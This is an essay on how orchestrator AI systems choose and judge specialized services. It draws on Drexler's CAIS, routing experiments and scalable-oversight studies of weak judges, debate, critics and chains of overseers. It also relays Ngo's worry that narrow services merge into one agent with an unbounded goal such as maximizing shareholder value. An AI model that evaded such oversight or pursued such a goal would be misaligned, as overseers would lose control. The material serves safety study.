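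Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, tested this answer on jobs with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. He thinks people handle such jobs with common sense, which presumably comes from understanding thousands of different subjects. He reports that Drexler thinks this work may need new kinds of AI that can reason across fields and learn as they go. In Drexler's view, such a system would still provide a service and would not have to be an agent.

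Alexander isn't sure that this is right. Animals and people direct their attention towards whatever serves their goals, and people also choose which books to read and whose advice to seek. He asks whether AI systems that do this will eventually outperform those that don't. The question is awkward for orchestrators, because deciding whose advice to seek is a large part of their job. Translation is a rather weak analogy for that job, since a translator is given its text, while an orchestrator has to decide what to find out next based on what it is trying to achieve. This needn't make the orchestrator dangerous, because its goal may end when it hands over the plant design.

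Limits on information could add some protection, although a network may infer some of what its developers withhold. Drexler thinks such inference is limited, since a system that knew physics but had never encountered language couldn't deduce a Wikipedia article. Developers can also give a system a good outside tool during training, which lets them see when the system uses it. If they reward economy as well, the system has little reason to develop the same ability internally. To check for a particular kind of information, they can train a second network to extract it from the system's internal representations. Drexler recommends this only for systems that aren't actively hiding what they know.

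Some of these limits would suit an orchestrator well. The solvent company could withhold its bank passwords and customer list, but not the chemistry report, because the orchestrator's job is to read it. Drexler doesn't say that any of these measures is necessary or sufficient, and he leaves the choice among them to later experience.

### One general model behind many services

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler calls generality "a challenge, not a default" and finds it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge. Developers have since built foundation models, large models that learn from text on nearly every subject. They adapt these to particular jobs with some further training, or just with written instructions.

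Adapting one general model to many jobs is usually much cheaper than training a separate model for each. Suppose a specialist model costs $100 million to train, while a general model costs $1 billion to train and $5 million to adapt to each field. For ten fields, the costs are about the same, at $1 billion for separate models and $1.05 billion for the general one. For forty fields, separate models cost $4 billion and the general model costs $1.2 billion. All forty services would then be built on the same general model and share any faults in it.

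Some of Drexler's first readers anticipated something like this. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo observes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services also need similar faculties, combining those services in one system would probably be more efficient, especially if the system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do. He doubts that such a system would still count as a service.

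In his summary of Drexler's report, Shah noted that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems built from separate parts. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power, but he thought a single agent would do better at most tasks once somebody could build one. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how a narrow service could predict the effects of a disruptive new technology with so few past cases to train on. A general reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, and he thought the world would then already have moved past CAIS.

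Foundation models change the argument about absorptive capacity but do not settle it. Premise 2 was that a specialist's output is outside knowledge to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator and the chemistry service are both versions of the same general model, the orchestrator already has much related knowledge and can probably understand the chemistry report, including the note about hydrogen chloride. Orchestrators will then be broadly competent because developers already have general models and find it convenient to use them, and the theory of the firm is no longer needed to predict this.

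Drexler's limits on information also become weaker. He expected systems to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, so a vision system, for example, could not prove theorems. Many general models can now interpret images and attempt proofs. Their developers can still control what information a model receives about a particular job and which tools it can use, but they can no longer assume that a model adapted to one field lacks knowledge of the others.

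The cost of running large models pushes some services back towards narrowness. A company that translates millions of documents has good reason to shrink its model until it can do little else, as Drexler's argument about optimization would predict. This pressure is weaker for an orchestrator, because it handles the widest range of material and its mistakes affect every service that depends on it. Saving money may therefore make the specialized services narrower while leaving the orchestrator broadly competent.

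### Drexler's later replies

Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, and that language models turned out differently. In his view, they significantly weaken, but don't refute, his argument that putting general ability into a single system adds needless complexity. He also thinks they support another part of his case. The same general model can translate in one place and answer medical questions in another, which suggests to him that general ability makes it easier to fill narrow roles. This repeats his second answer, and his case now depends on it much more than it did in 2019.

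He applies the same idea to whole systems in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He observes that systems with several components are now dominant and that orchestration is central to them. He recommends organizing them like a large human project. Several models would propose competing plans and criticize one another's, and people would choose among the plans with advice from AI. Specialized systems would then carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets, while others monitored the results. Drexler points out that human institutions can reach the Moon this way even though nobody in them understands everything.

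That is true, but it doesn't show that a thin coordinator is enough, and the gearbox failures suggest it may not be. The Moon example does support dividing the necessary breadth among several people or services, so that none has all of it.

Drexler also expects advances that would let developers move knowledge out of a model's parameters and into separate stores that they can update. Developers might then be able to choose which fields an orchestrator knows about, regaining some of the control they lost with foundation models. This is still a forecast, and moving the knowledge would help only if the model could coordinate well without it.

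In 2019, Ngo objected to requiring that people be able to understand what each module of an AI does and how the modules communicate, though he had no objection to modules themselves. He expected modules that learned their own ways of communicating to be far more competitive. Drexler's model needs services with known tasks, because otherwise, as Ngo says, we could call each lobe of the brain a service. So far, Drexler has done better on how modules communicate, since the parts of many systems built from language models exchange instructions and reports in ordinary language. This may be because the models learned from human writing, and developers might abandon ordinary language if they found something faster.

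### A general model directing copies of itself

The 2026 system AOrchestra treats the model as just one of an agent's settings. If a developer chooses the same general model for the orchestrator and all its sub-agents, the model directs copies of itself that differ only in their tasks, the information they can see and the tools they can use.

An orchestrator of this kind could handle the gap in the solvent plant's services without any embeddings. It would tell a copy to act as a corrosion engineer, attach the chemistry report, and give the copy access to a database of alloys. Drexler imagined a service that would train a new system to fill the gap, but a paragraph of instructions is enough here if the general model already knows about corrosion. If the plant needs an expert on an obscure waste-water microbe that the model knows nothing about, instructions alone won't help. The copy would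 need documents or tools containing the missing knowledge, or the orchestrator would have to find an outside specialist.

Copies therefore give the orchestrator little knowledge that it lacks. They are useful because each can concentrate on one part of the job, and several can work at once. The developer can also limit what each copy sees and which tools it has, much as Drexler recommended. But a copy that knows all about acids and steel will still design the same bad reactor if those limits leave it with only the pressure and temperature. The company's best protection is that the orchestrator, which did receive the note, knows about acids and steel too.

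This arrangement keeps much of Drexler's design, including bounded roles, visible exchanges and limits at the boundaries, but it lacks the narrow coordinator of his first answer. Its safety depends on whether the orchestrator's job stays bounded, and Ngo gave a reason to doubt that it will. He argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. A company that already had a general model directing copies of itself might create such a system by changing only the orchestrator's instruction and tools.

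## Choosing the right service, including services that are new

The first of Cohen and Levinthal's three abilities is recognizing the value of outside knowledge. For an orchestrator, this mostly means predicting which service will do a task well. Recent experiments suggest that a system can predict this even for tasks it could rarely do itself, but they give less reason to expect accurate predictions about new kinds of service.

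### Five ways to choose

Suppose the solvent company's orchestrator has realized it needs to ask which metal to use for the reactor, and three services advise on materials. It could choose among them in at least five ways.

- A developer writes a fixed rule, such as "send questions about metals to service A". The orchestrator only has to recognize that the question is about metals. The developer has to know that A is good, and has to rewrite the rule when a better service appears.
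- A developer collects past questions, records which services answered each one correctly, and trains a router to predict the best service for a new question. The router may learn that A is good on acids and B on high temperatures without anyone writing this down.
- Each service comes with a written description of its strengths, weaknesses and price. The orchestrator compares the descriptions with the question, so it has to understand both.
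- Somebody gives every service the same test questions, called probes, and marks the answers. The orchestrator finds the probes most like its own question and picks the service that did best on them.
- The orchestrator puts its question to all three services, perhaps several times each, and goes by how well the answers agree. It needs to be able to tell whether two answers are the same, but not whether either is right.

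The first four methods let the orchestrator pay for one answer, while the last requires it to pay for all of them.

### A small model that calls larger ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to solve hard problems by calling other models and tools. It could call general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini, models specialized in mathematics or code, and tools for searching the web and running programs. In each of up to 50 turns, it reasoned about what to do next, made a call and read the result.

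The orchestrator chooses partly by reading descriptions of the models. The researchers had each model attempt ten sample tasks, then had another language model write the description from the tasks, the attempts and a record of which succeeded. The description of Qwen3-32B rates it strong in biology but mixed in chemistry, and notably weak on exact chemical names. An orchestrator designing a solvent plant could use that warning. But ten tasks are little evidence for rating a model on several sciences, the humanities and programming.

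The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. A failed attempt scored zero, while a successful one's score could depend on its cost, its speed and whether it used the tools the user preferred. The researchers varied the available tools and their prices between training tasks so that the model couldn't just memorize which one to call.

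They tested the result on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many academic subjects, FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench has customer-service conversations that require software tools. The table gives scores in percent and, for the first two benchmarks, the average cost per question in US cents. Qwen3-8B is the model the researchers started from.

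| Model in charge | What it could call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 3.2 | 24.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
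| Trained 8B orchestrator | Tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 with basic tools on all three benchmarks, at less than a third of the cost. One benchmark was an exam on which the orchestrator's base model, working alone, could answer only 3 percent of the questions. An orchestrator evidently needs much less depth in a subject to choose an expert than to answer the questions itself.

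But most of the improvement came before any training. Qwen3-8B scored 30.6 percent on the exam as soon as it could call other models. In a pilot test on 300 of the exam's problems, it called GPT-5 73 percent of the time. An orchestrator needs very little knowledge to choose between services if one of them is best at nearly everything. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds, mostly by teaching the model when it could do without GPT-5.

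GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models than when it worked alone, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini. It delegated badly even though it knew far more than the 8B model about every subject in the exam. Broad knowledge is therefore not enough to make a good orchestrator, though it may still be necessary.

The experiment also tested the choice between specialists less than it seems to. The trained orchestrator made about eight calls per problem, and on average only 0.3 of them went to models built for mathematics or code. Nearly all its other calls to models went to general ones of varying strength and price. It was mainly learning when a strong model is worth paying for, which is a different skill from knowing which field's specialist to ask.

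In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar skill in a 7B orchestrator that was given anonymous profiles of the available models, covering their capabilities, costs and tools. During training, the share of calls going to the weaker, cheaper model rose from 59 to 75 percent on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55 to 32 percent on tasks in a simulated household. The orchestrator had learned which kinds of work needed the stronger model, but it too was choosing mainly between levels of strength.

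### Small models are not narrow

The 8-billion-parameter orchestrator has a little knowledge of nearly every subject, so it is broader than the thin coordinator of Drexler's first answer. Qwen3-8B is a general language model that learned from text on a huge range of subjects before it was trained to call tools, so it could already distinguish a question about enzymes from one about Roman law. Its 24 percent on FRAMES without tools is some evidence of this breadth, since those questions draw on facts from all over Wikipedia.

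Training a planner for the job may matter more than its size. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) had an untrained model with 27 billion parameters plan for six smaller models. The system averaged 36.6 percent over eight benchmarks, slightly below the 38.3 percent it averaged with an untrained 8B planner. Training the 8B planner for the job raised the average to 51.5 percent.

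To find out whether a narrow orchestrator would be good enough, researchers would have to build one. For example, they could train a model on text with all the chemistry removed and see whether it still sent chemistry problems to the right service. Neither Su and colleagues nor Wu and Lu did this. Their results suggest that an orchestrator doesn't need deep knowledge of every field, but it may still need slight knowledge of each.

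### Choosing by agreement

A rule that counts matching answers uses no knowledge of any field, so it is a better test of how well an orchestrator can choose without such knowledge. *SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies such a rule to small language models. Each model answers the same question several times without seeing the others' answers. The rule selects the model that gives the same answer most often and uses that answer. If two models tie, it selects the one with the better record on earlier questions.

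With three small models, the rule got 61.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The best of the three got 56.8 percent alone, or 58.0 percent when it answered each problem repeatedly and its most common answer counted. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the rule got 42.1 percent, no better than the 42.4 percent the best model got by answering repeatedly. Having the small models debate was worse than using the best one alone, because debate tended to lead them to the same mistake.

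The results improved when Wang and colleagues picked models with complementary strengths. One pair with a total of 51 billion parameters scored 49.9 percent on GPQA, compared with 44.9 percent for a single model with 72 billion. With two much stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule scored 60.1 percent on GPQA, while neither model scored above 51.1 percent alone. The rule also worked when one model was a specialist. A coding model paired with a general one solved 93.9 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 89.3 percent for the coding model alone.

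The rule fails when a model is consistently wrong, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, studied how much it helps to take the models' past records into account. They expressed many common selection rules as settings of one formula and tried them on the same saved answers from seven small models. One simple version gives each answer a a score of

W(a) = Σ r_i P_ia, with r_i = acc_i^κ / Σ acc_j^κ

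where

- P_ia is the share of model i's attempts that gave answer a;
- acc_i is model i's accuracy on earlier questions;
- r_i is the weight that the rule gives to model i;
- κ determines how much past accuracy counts. When κ is 0 all models have equal weight, and as κ rises the weight shifts to the most accurate model.

Suppose the orchestrator asks the three materials services ten times each which metal can hold wet hydrogen chloride. These figures are invented.

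| Service | Past accuracy | Times it answered "nickel alloy" | Times it answered "stainless steel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| B | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| C | 40% | 4 | 6 |

If every answer counts equally, stainless steel wins by 18 to 12. Choosing the most consistent service also gives stainless steel, because service B gives that answer every time. With κ = 2, service A gets a weight of about 0.67 and the others get 0.17 each, so the nickel alloy wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

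Zhang and Yao found that weighting models by their records mattered more than any other setting. It raised the best score on GPQA from 39.1 to 43.3 percent and on competition mathematics from 73.4 to 79.4 percent, but added only about one point on two other benchmarks. So a counting rule benefits most from a record of which models have been right before, and to produce that record, someone who knew the correct answers had to mark the models' earlier ones.

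They also report that the right answer was often available but hard to identify. On GPQA, at least one of the seven models gave the right answer 78.5 percent of the time, far more often than the best rule chose it. That gap exaggerates what a better rule could achieve, because GPQA questions have four options and seven models guessing independently would include the right answer about 87 percent of the time. On a set of arithmetic word problems, where guesses rarely succeed, the gap was only 6 points. Adding models didn't reliably improve accuracy, which usually peaked with three or four because extra models also brought in more wrong answers.

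Agreement between services can only help an orchestrator choose among those that answer the same question in a comparable form. It can't show whether the solvent plant needs a materials service, and it is a poor test of whole plant designs, because two sound designs may have little in common. It also doesn't protect against a badly written request, since three engineering services given only the pressure and temperature might all return the same unsuitable stainless steel reactor.

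### Services the orchestrator has never used

New services are a problem for a trained router because it has learned only about the services it was trained with. Wu and Lu describe one router that gives each available model a score. If a developer adds another model, the router has no score for that model until someone retrains the router. An orchestrator that learns by trial and error to give mathematics to "worker 3" has a similar problem, because it has learned which worker to use but not what makes a worker good at mathematics.

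To remedy this, Wu and Lu take the choice of worker away from the planner. An 8B planner divides the task into parts without being told which workers are available. A separate program, which they call the matcher, then chooses workers in four steps.

1. Every worker attempts the same 55,676 probes, and the matcher records whether it passed or failed each one. A new worker only has to take this test, and nobody has to retrain anything.
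2. When a subtask arrives, the matcher uses vector matching, much as Drexler proposed, to find the probes most similar to it. Similar probes get more weight, but near-duplicates get less, so a thousand almost identical algebra problems can't dominate.
3. The matcher gives each worker a score, which is the weighted share of probes that it passed. If three relevant probes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a worker that passed the first and the last scores 0.7.
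4. The matcher can also learn from experience. After each job it adjusts its estimates according to whether the final answer was right, and it sometimes tries a worker it is unsure about in order to learn more.

To test this, the researchers replaced all six workers with four new ones and switched off the learning in the fourth step. They compared their system with Conductor, an orchestrator that learns to assign work to particular workers. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks, in percent.

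| | Six original workers | Four new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| All workers answer and one combines the answers | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 40.9 |
| Wu and Lu's system | 51.5 | 50.2 |

The new workers were slightly better than the old ones, yet Conductor's score fell by 3.1 points, to about the level of the best worker alone. Wu and Lu's system lost only 1.3 points. This supports their claim that trained orchestrators struggle to exploit workers they haven't seen, but the effect is modest. Their system already led by 7.5 points with the original workers, and its lead grew to 9.3 with the new ones. The test was also hard for Conductor because the new workers were listed under the numbers it had learned for the old ones, and it had no information about what the new ones could do.

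Orchestrators that read descriptions seem to cope better. When Su and colleagues gave their trained orchestrator a set of models it had never called, along with new descriptions, it scored 22.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. The next best model in charge of the same set scored 17.8 percent. The trained orchestrator's score was well below its earlier 37.1 percent, but the new set may just have been weaker, since it didn't include GPT-5. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator improved both when they added a third model to its original two and when they gave it more detailed profiles. MasRouter, another trained system, lost 7.8 to 9.0 points in the same tests. Learning about particular workers probably hurts an orchestrator more than training itself does.

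### What probes can miss

Probing seems to offer a way out of lockout, in which a firm that stopped learning can no longer tell that a new technology is valuable. Conductor was in a mild version of that state, because it still functioned but gained nothing from better workers. With probes, developers can run a new service through a test of 56,000 questions at any time, and the matcher can use the service immediately afterward.

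However, probes can only reveal strengths that somebody thought to test for. Wu and Lu measured this by having the matcher pick one worker for each question. When the probes included questions from the same collections as the test, the matcher's choices were right 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for always using the best worker. When they removed every probe from the collection they were testing on, the matcher's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.2, so it was scarcely better than always using the best worker on collections the probes didn't cover.

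Feedback from real jobs could fill the gaps, but slowly. Feedback on 15,000 automatically marked examples raised the system's average from 51.3 to 52.9 percent. The solvent company might design one plant every few years, and would take a long time to learn whether each design was good.

Suppose a developer releases an excellent service for identifying waste-water microbes, but no probe covers the subject. The matcher would score the service on loosely related biology questions, where it may be no better than a general model. The service would then get little work, and so little feedback to correct its score. Cohen and Levinthal described this trap for firms that do little research, but the orchestrator would fall into it only because the people who wrote its probes had not considered microbes.

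The matcher partly guards against this by passing the planner a measure of how closely the available probes resemble the subtask, so the planner can detect when an estimate is poorly supported. In Wu and Lu's system, the planner can then assign more workers, but it can't look for one outside the group. They suggest adding that ability in future work.

Probing therefore mostly shifts the need for related knowledge from the orchestrator to the people who write the probes. The orchestrator can choose a chemistry service without knowing chemistry because someone who knew chemistry wrote the questions and the correct answers. About 69 percent of Wu and Lu's probes come from two large collections of general knowledge and reasoning questions, so their matcher relies heavily on the broad knowledge of the people who wrote them. Descriptions also depend on knowledge from outside the orchestrator. In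 Su and colleagues' system, another language model had to read the ten attempts and summarize them usefully.

Moving the knowledge out of the orchestrator still helps the case for a thin one. Thousands of orchestrators can use the same probes. A chemist who writes probes on corrosion doesn't need to know any finance, so the set can cover many fields without any one contributor knowing them all. And a table of passes and failures can't make plans or pursue goals, so it is a safer place to keep broad knowledge than a capable agent. But whoever maintains the probes has to notice that a new field exists and find someone who can write questions about it, preferably before the orchestrator needs a service from that field.

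## Judging work that the orchestrator could not do itself

An orchestrator has to judge whether a service's answer is reliable and understand it well enough to use it. For an orchestrator, these two tasks make up most of assimilation, the second of Cohen and Levinthal's three abilities. A thin coordinator is workable only if it can do both in fields where it couldn't have produced the answer itself.

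### Why checking can be easier than doing

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a minute and requires only multiplication. Someone who judges answers like this can know much less than whoever produced them.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A reader can look up each statement in a report on a solvent's hazards, but to notice that the report leaves one out, the reader has to know about that hazard already or know where to find a full list. The solvent plant failed in this way, since the reactor design did not mention acid.

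Language models seem to be better at checking answers than at solving problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models that solved 60 to 74 percent of a set of hard programming and logic problems were right 76 to 91 percent of the time when they judged proposed answers. Part of the difference comes from the format, since a judge that guesses between "right" and "wrong" will be right about half the time, while a solver that guesses will almost never be.

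### Goods that buyers can't judge

Economists sort goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as an office chair, before they pay for it. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after they have tried it. They may never learn the quality of a credence good, because they lack the expertise or because finding out would cost more than it is worth.

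A single reactor design can be all three. The solvent company can see the quoted price before ordering. It will discover the corrosion after some months of use. But even if the reactor runs for twenty years without bursting, the company won't know whether the walls were twice as thick as they needed to be.

Credence goods are a problem for an orchestrator that chooses services by their past records, because those records depend on someone grading past answers. If nobody can tell that a reactor's walls are too thick, the service that designed them keeps its good record. The service's training may even have caused the fault, since training that penalizes burst reactors but not wasted steel will tend to produce thick walls.

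The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem in 1962. Buyers can't know what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they have it and no longer need to pay. Sellers therefore keep it hidden, and buyers have to guess at its value.

Software could protect sellers from buyers who read a report and keep what they learned without paying. Developers can restart an AI system from a saved state, so a copy of the orchestrator, unlike a human buyer, could read a whole chemistry report, decide whether to buy it, and keep nothing if it declined. The buyer's problem is harder to solve, because a buyer can learn a report's value by reading it only if they know enough to judge it. An orchestrator that knew little chemistry could read ten reaction routes for free and still not know which one to buy.

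### How much a judge improves the answers

Suppose a specialist answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge then flags the answers it classifies as wrong, and the orchestrator uses only the rest.

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 | 20 | 80% |
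| Weak | 50% | 20% | 64 | 10 | 86% |
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 76 | 2 | 97% |
| Indiscriminate | 30% | 30% | 56 | 14 | 80% |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after judging = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

where

- the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, which is 4 for this specialist;
- d is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags;
- f is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake.

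The weak judge multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, from 4 to 6.4. The strong judge multiplies them by 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, from 4 to 38. A judge that flags right and wrong answers at the same rate (d = f) multiplies the odds by 1, however strict it is, so a judge is useful only if it flags wrong answers more often than right ones.

The orchestrator might manage this without knowing any chemistry, because careless reports often have missing units or contradict themselves, and it can notice both. But this works only while careless writing and bad chemistry go together. If a service writes fluently whether or not its chemistry is right, the orchestrator can't use these signs to tell good reports from bad ones, and d falls towards f.

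A judge also helps less when the specialist is less accurate. If the specialist gets only 20 of the 100 questions right, 29 percent of the answers that the weak judge accepts are correct, compared with 70 percent for the strong judge. The orchestrator would need its best judge for the jobs that its services are most likely to get wrong.

The weak judge rejects 16 right answers along with the 10 wrong ones. The orchestrator could send those questions back to the same specialist. If each new attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, 86 percent of the answers it finally accepts will still be correct. But if the specialist makes the same mistakes every time and the judge decides afresh on each attempt, every wrong answer is eventually accepted, and accuracy falls back to 80 percent. The orchestrator would do better to send rejected questions to a different service.

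### Experiments with weak judges

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system. In an early experiment, people who answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), other researchers have found that the benefits of such collaboration depend heavily on the task.

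An orchestrator that reads one specialist's report and perhaps asks a few questions is using what researchers call consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer before a weaker judge. The usual alternative is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But assigning consultants wrong answers makes consultancy look worse than it would be with an ordinary specialist, which argues for the answer it believes.

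Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. They had a strong model propose a solution and argue for it. In the debate condition, the strong model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

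The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approved everything could not score above 50. The table's last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, critic |
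|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped a lot in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, the judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. For the weak judge in the earlier calculation, catching 60 percent of errors instead of 50 would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 86 to 89 percent.

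Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections for itself. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where the judges often summarized what the critic had said without checking it. With only five pairings, the researchers can't fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of general differences in ability.

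Gemini 3 Flash is the most encouraging case for a coordinator with little expertise of its own. It could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but with a critic's help it judged solutions about as well as the critic did. However, a grid puzzle contains everything the judge needs. If the critic points to a square that breaks the rule, the judge can look at that square. But to check an objection about corrosion in a reactor design, the judge would need facts about acids and steel that aren't in the design.

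Even so, looking up whether hydrochloric acid attacks stainless steel is far easier than thinking to ask. A critic turns an omission into a specific claim that a less knowledgeable judge may be able to check. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could do the same for a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they didn't test this. The critic would also need to see the chemistry service's note.

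All of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. Replacing the critic with a second consultant, which argued for its own solution, did not close the gap on the programming problems. An orchestrator therefore needs one independent objection more than a long argument or another advocate.

Very weak judges may need something other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models with different answers worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3 percent on average but hurt two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The researchers suggest that weak judges find it easier to verify an agreed answer than to weigh sophisticated competing arguments, while stronger judges learn something from the conflict. These figures come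 from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

### How far apart judge and specialist can be

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gives both players Elo ratings like those of chess players. A player's rating at the game rises with its general ability, but only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the player is incompetent at the task and slightly more ability makes no difference. Once it reaches the upper plateau, further ability no longer raises its rating. Engels fitted the model to four games: debate, finding hidden flaws in code, a war game and the party game Mafia. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability, but that oversight in every game became less reliable as the stronger system improved.

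If knowledge works the same way as general ability, the lower plateau implies that a few facts about each field may not improve an orchestrator's judgement at all until it has enough of them. This is an extrapolation, because the model describes general ability.

Engels also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. A company could put such a chain between its orchestrator and a very capable specialist. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with an advantage of D points wins with probability

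1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules of the game are worth 400 points to the overseer and the specialist is 400 points stronger. The advantages cancel out, so the overseer succeeds half the time. Adding one judge halfway between them gives each step a 200-point advantage and a 76 percent chance of success, so both steps succeed 58 percent of the time. With three judges in between, each of the four steps succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time, because each added judge adds another step that can fail.

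All the AI judges in these experiments were general language models. Like the small orchestrators that learned to choose services, they had some knowledge of the subject but less depth than the specialists.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics provides the best example of a judge that can check work it could not do itself. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The program does not need mathematical insight or information about how anyone found the proof. It flags practically every invalid formal proof and no valid ones.

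Written proofs are much harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and said their correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). After experts had commented, the company thought at least five of the ten were probably right, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). In August, OpenAI released ten new results, this time with a formal proof of each, and took responsibility for their correctness (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

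OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was much larger and had both kinds of proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the work to be right or fixable, and worried mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

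OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

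Even experts found parts of the release hard to judge. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This verdict is weak evidence unless we know how often the model says the same about correct proofs (f in the judging calculation).

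A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. An orchestrator could not have picked out those seven without some of Buzzard's knowledge of what number theorists care about.

### What a formal proof proves

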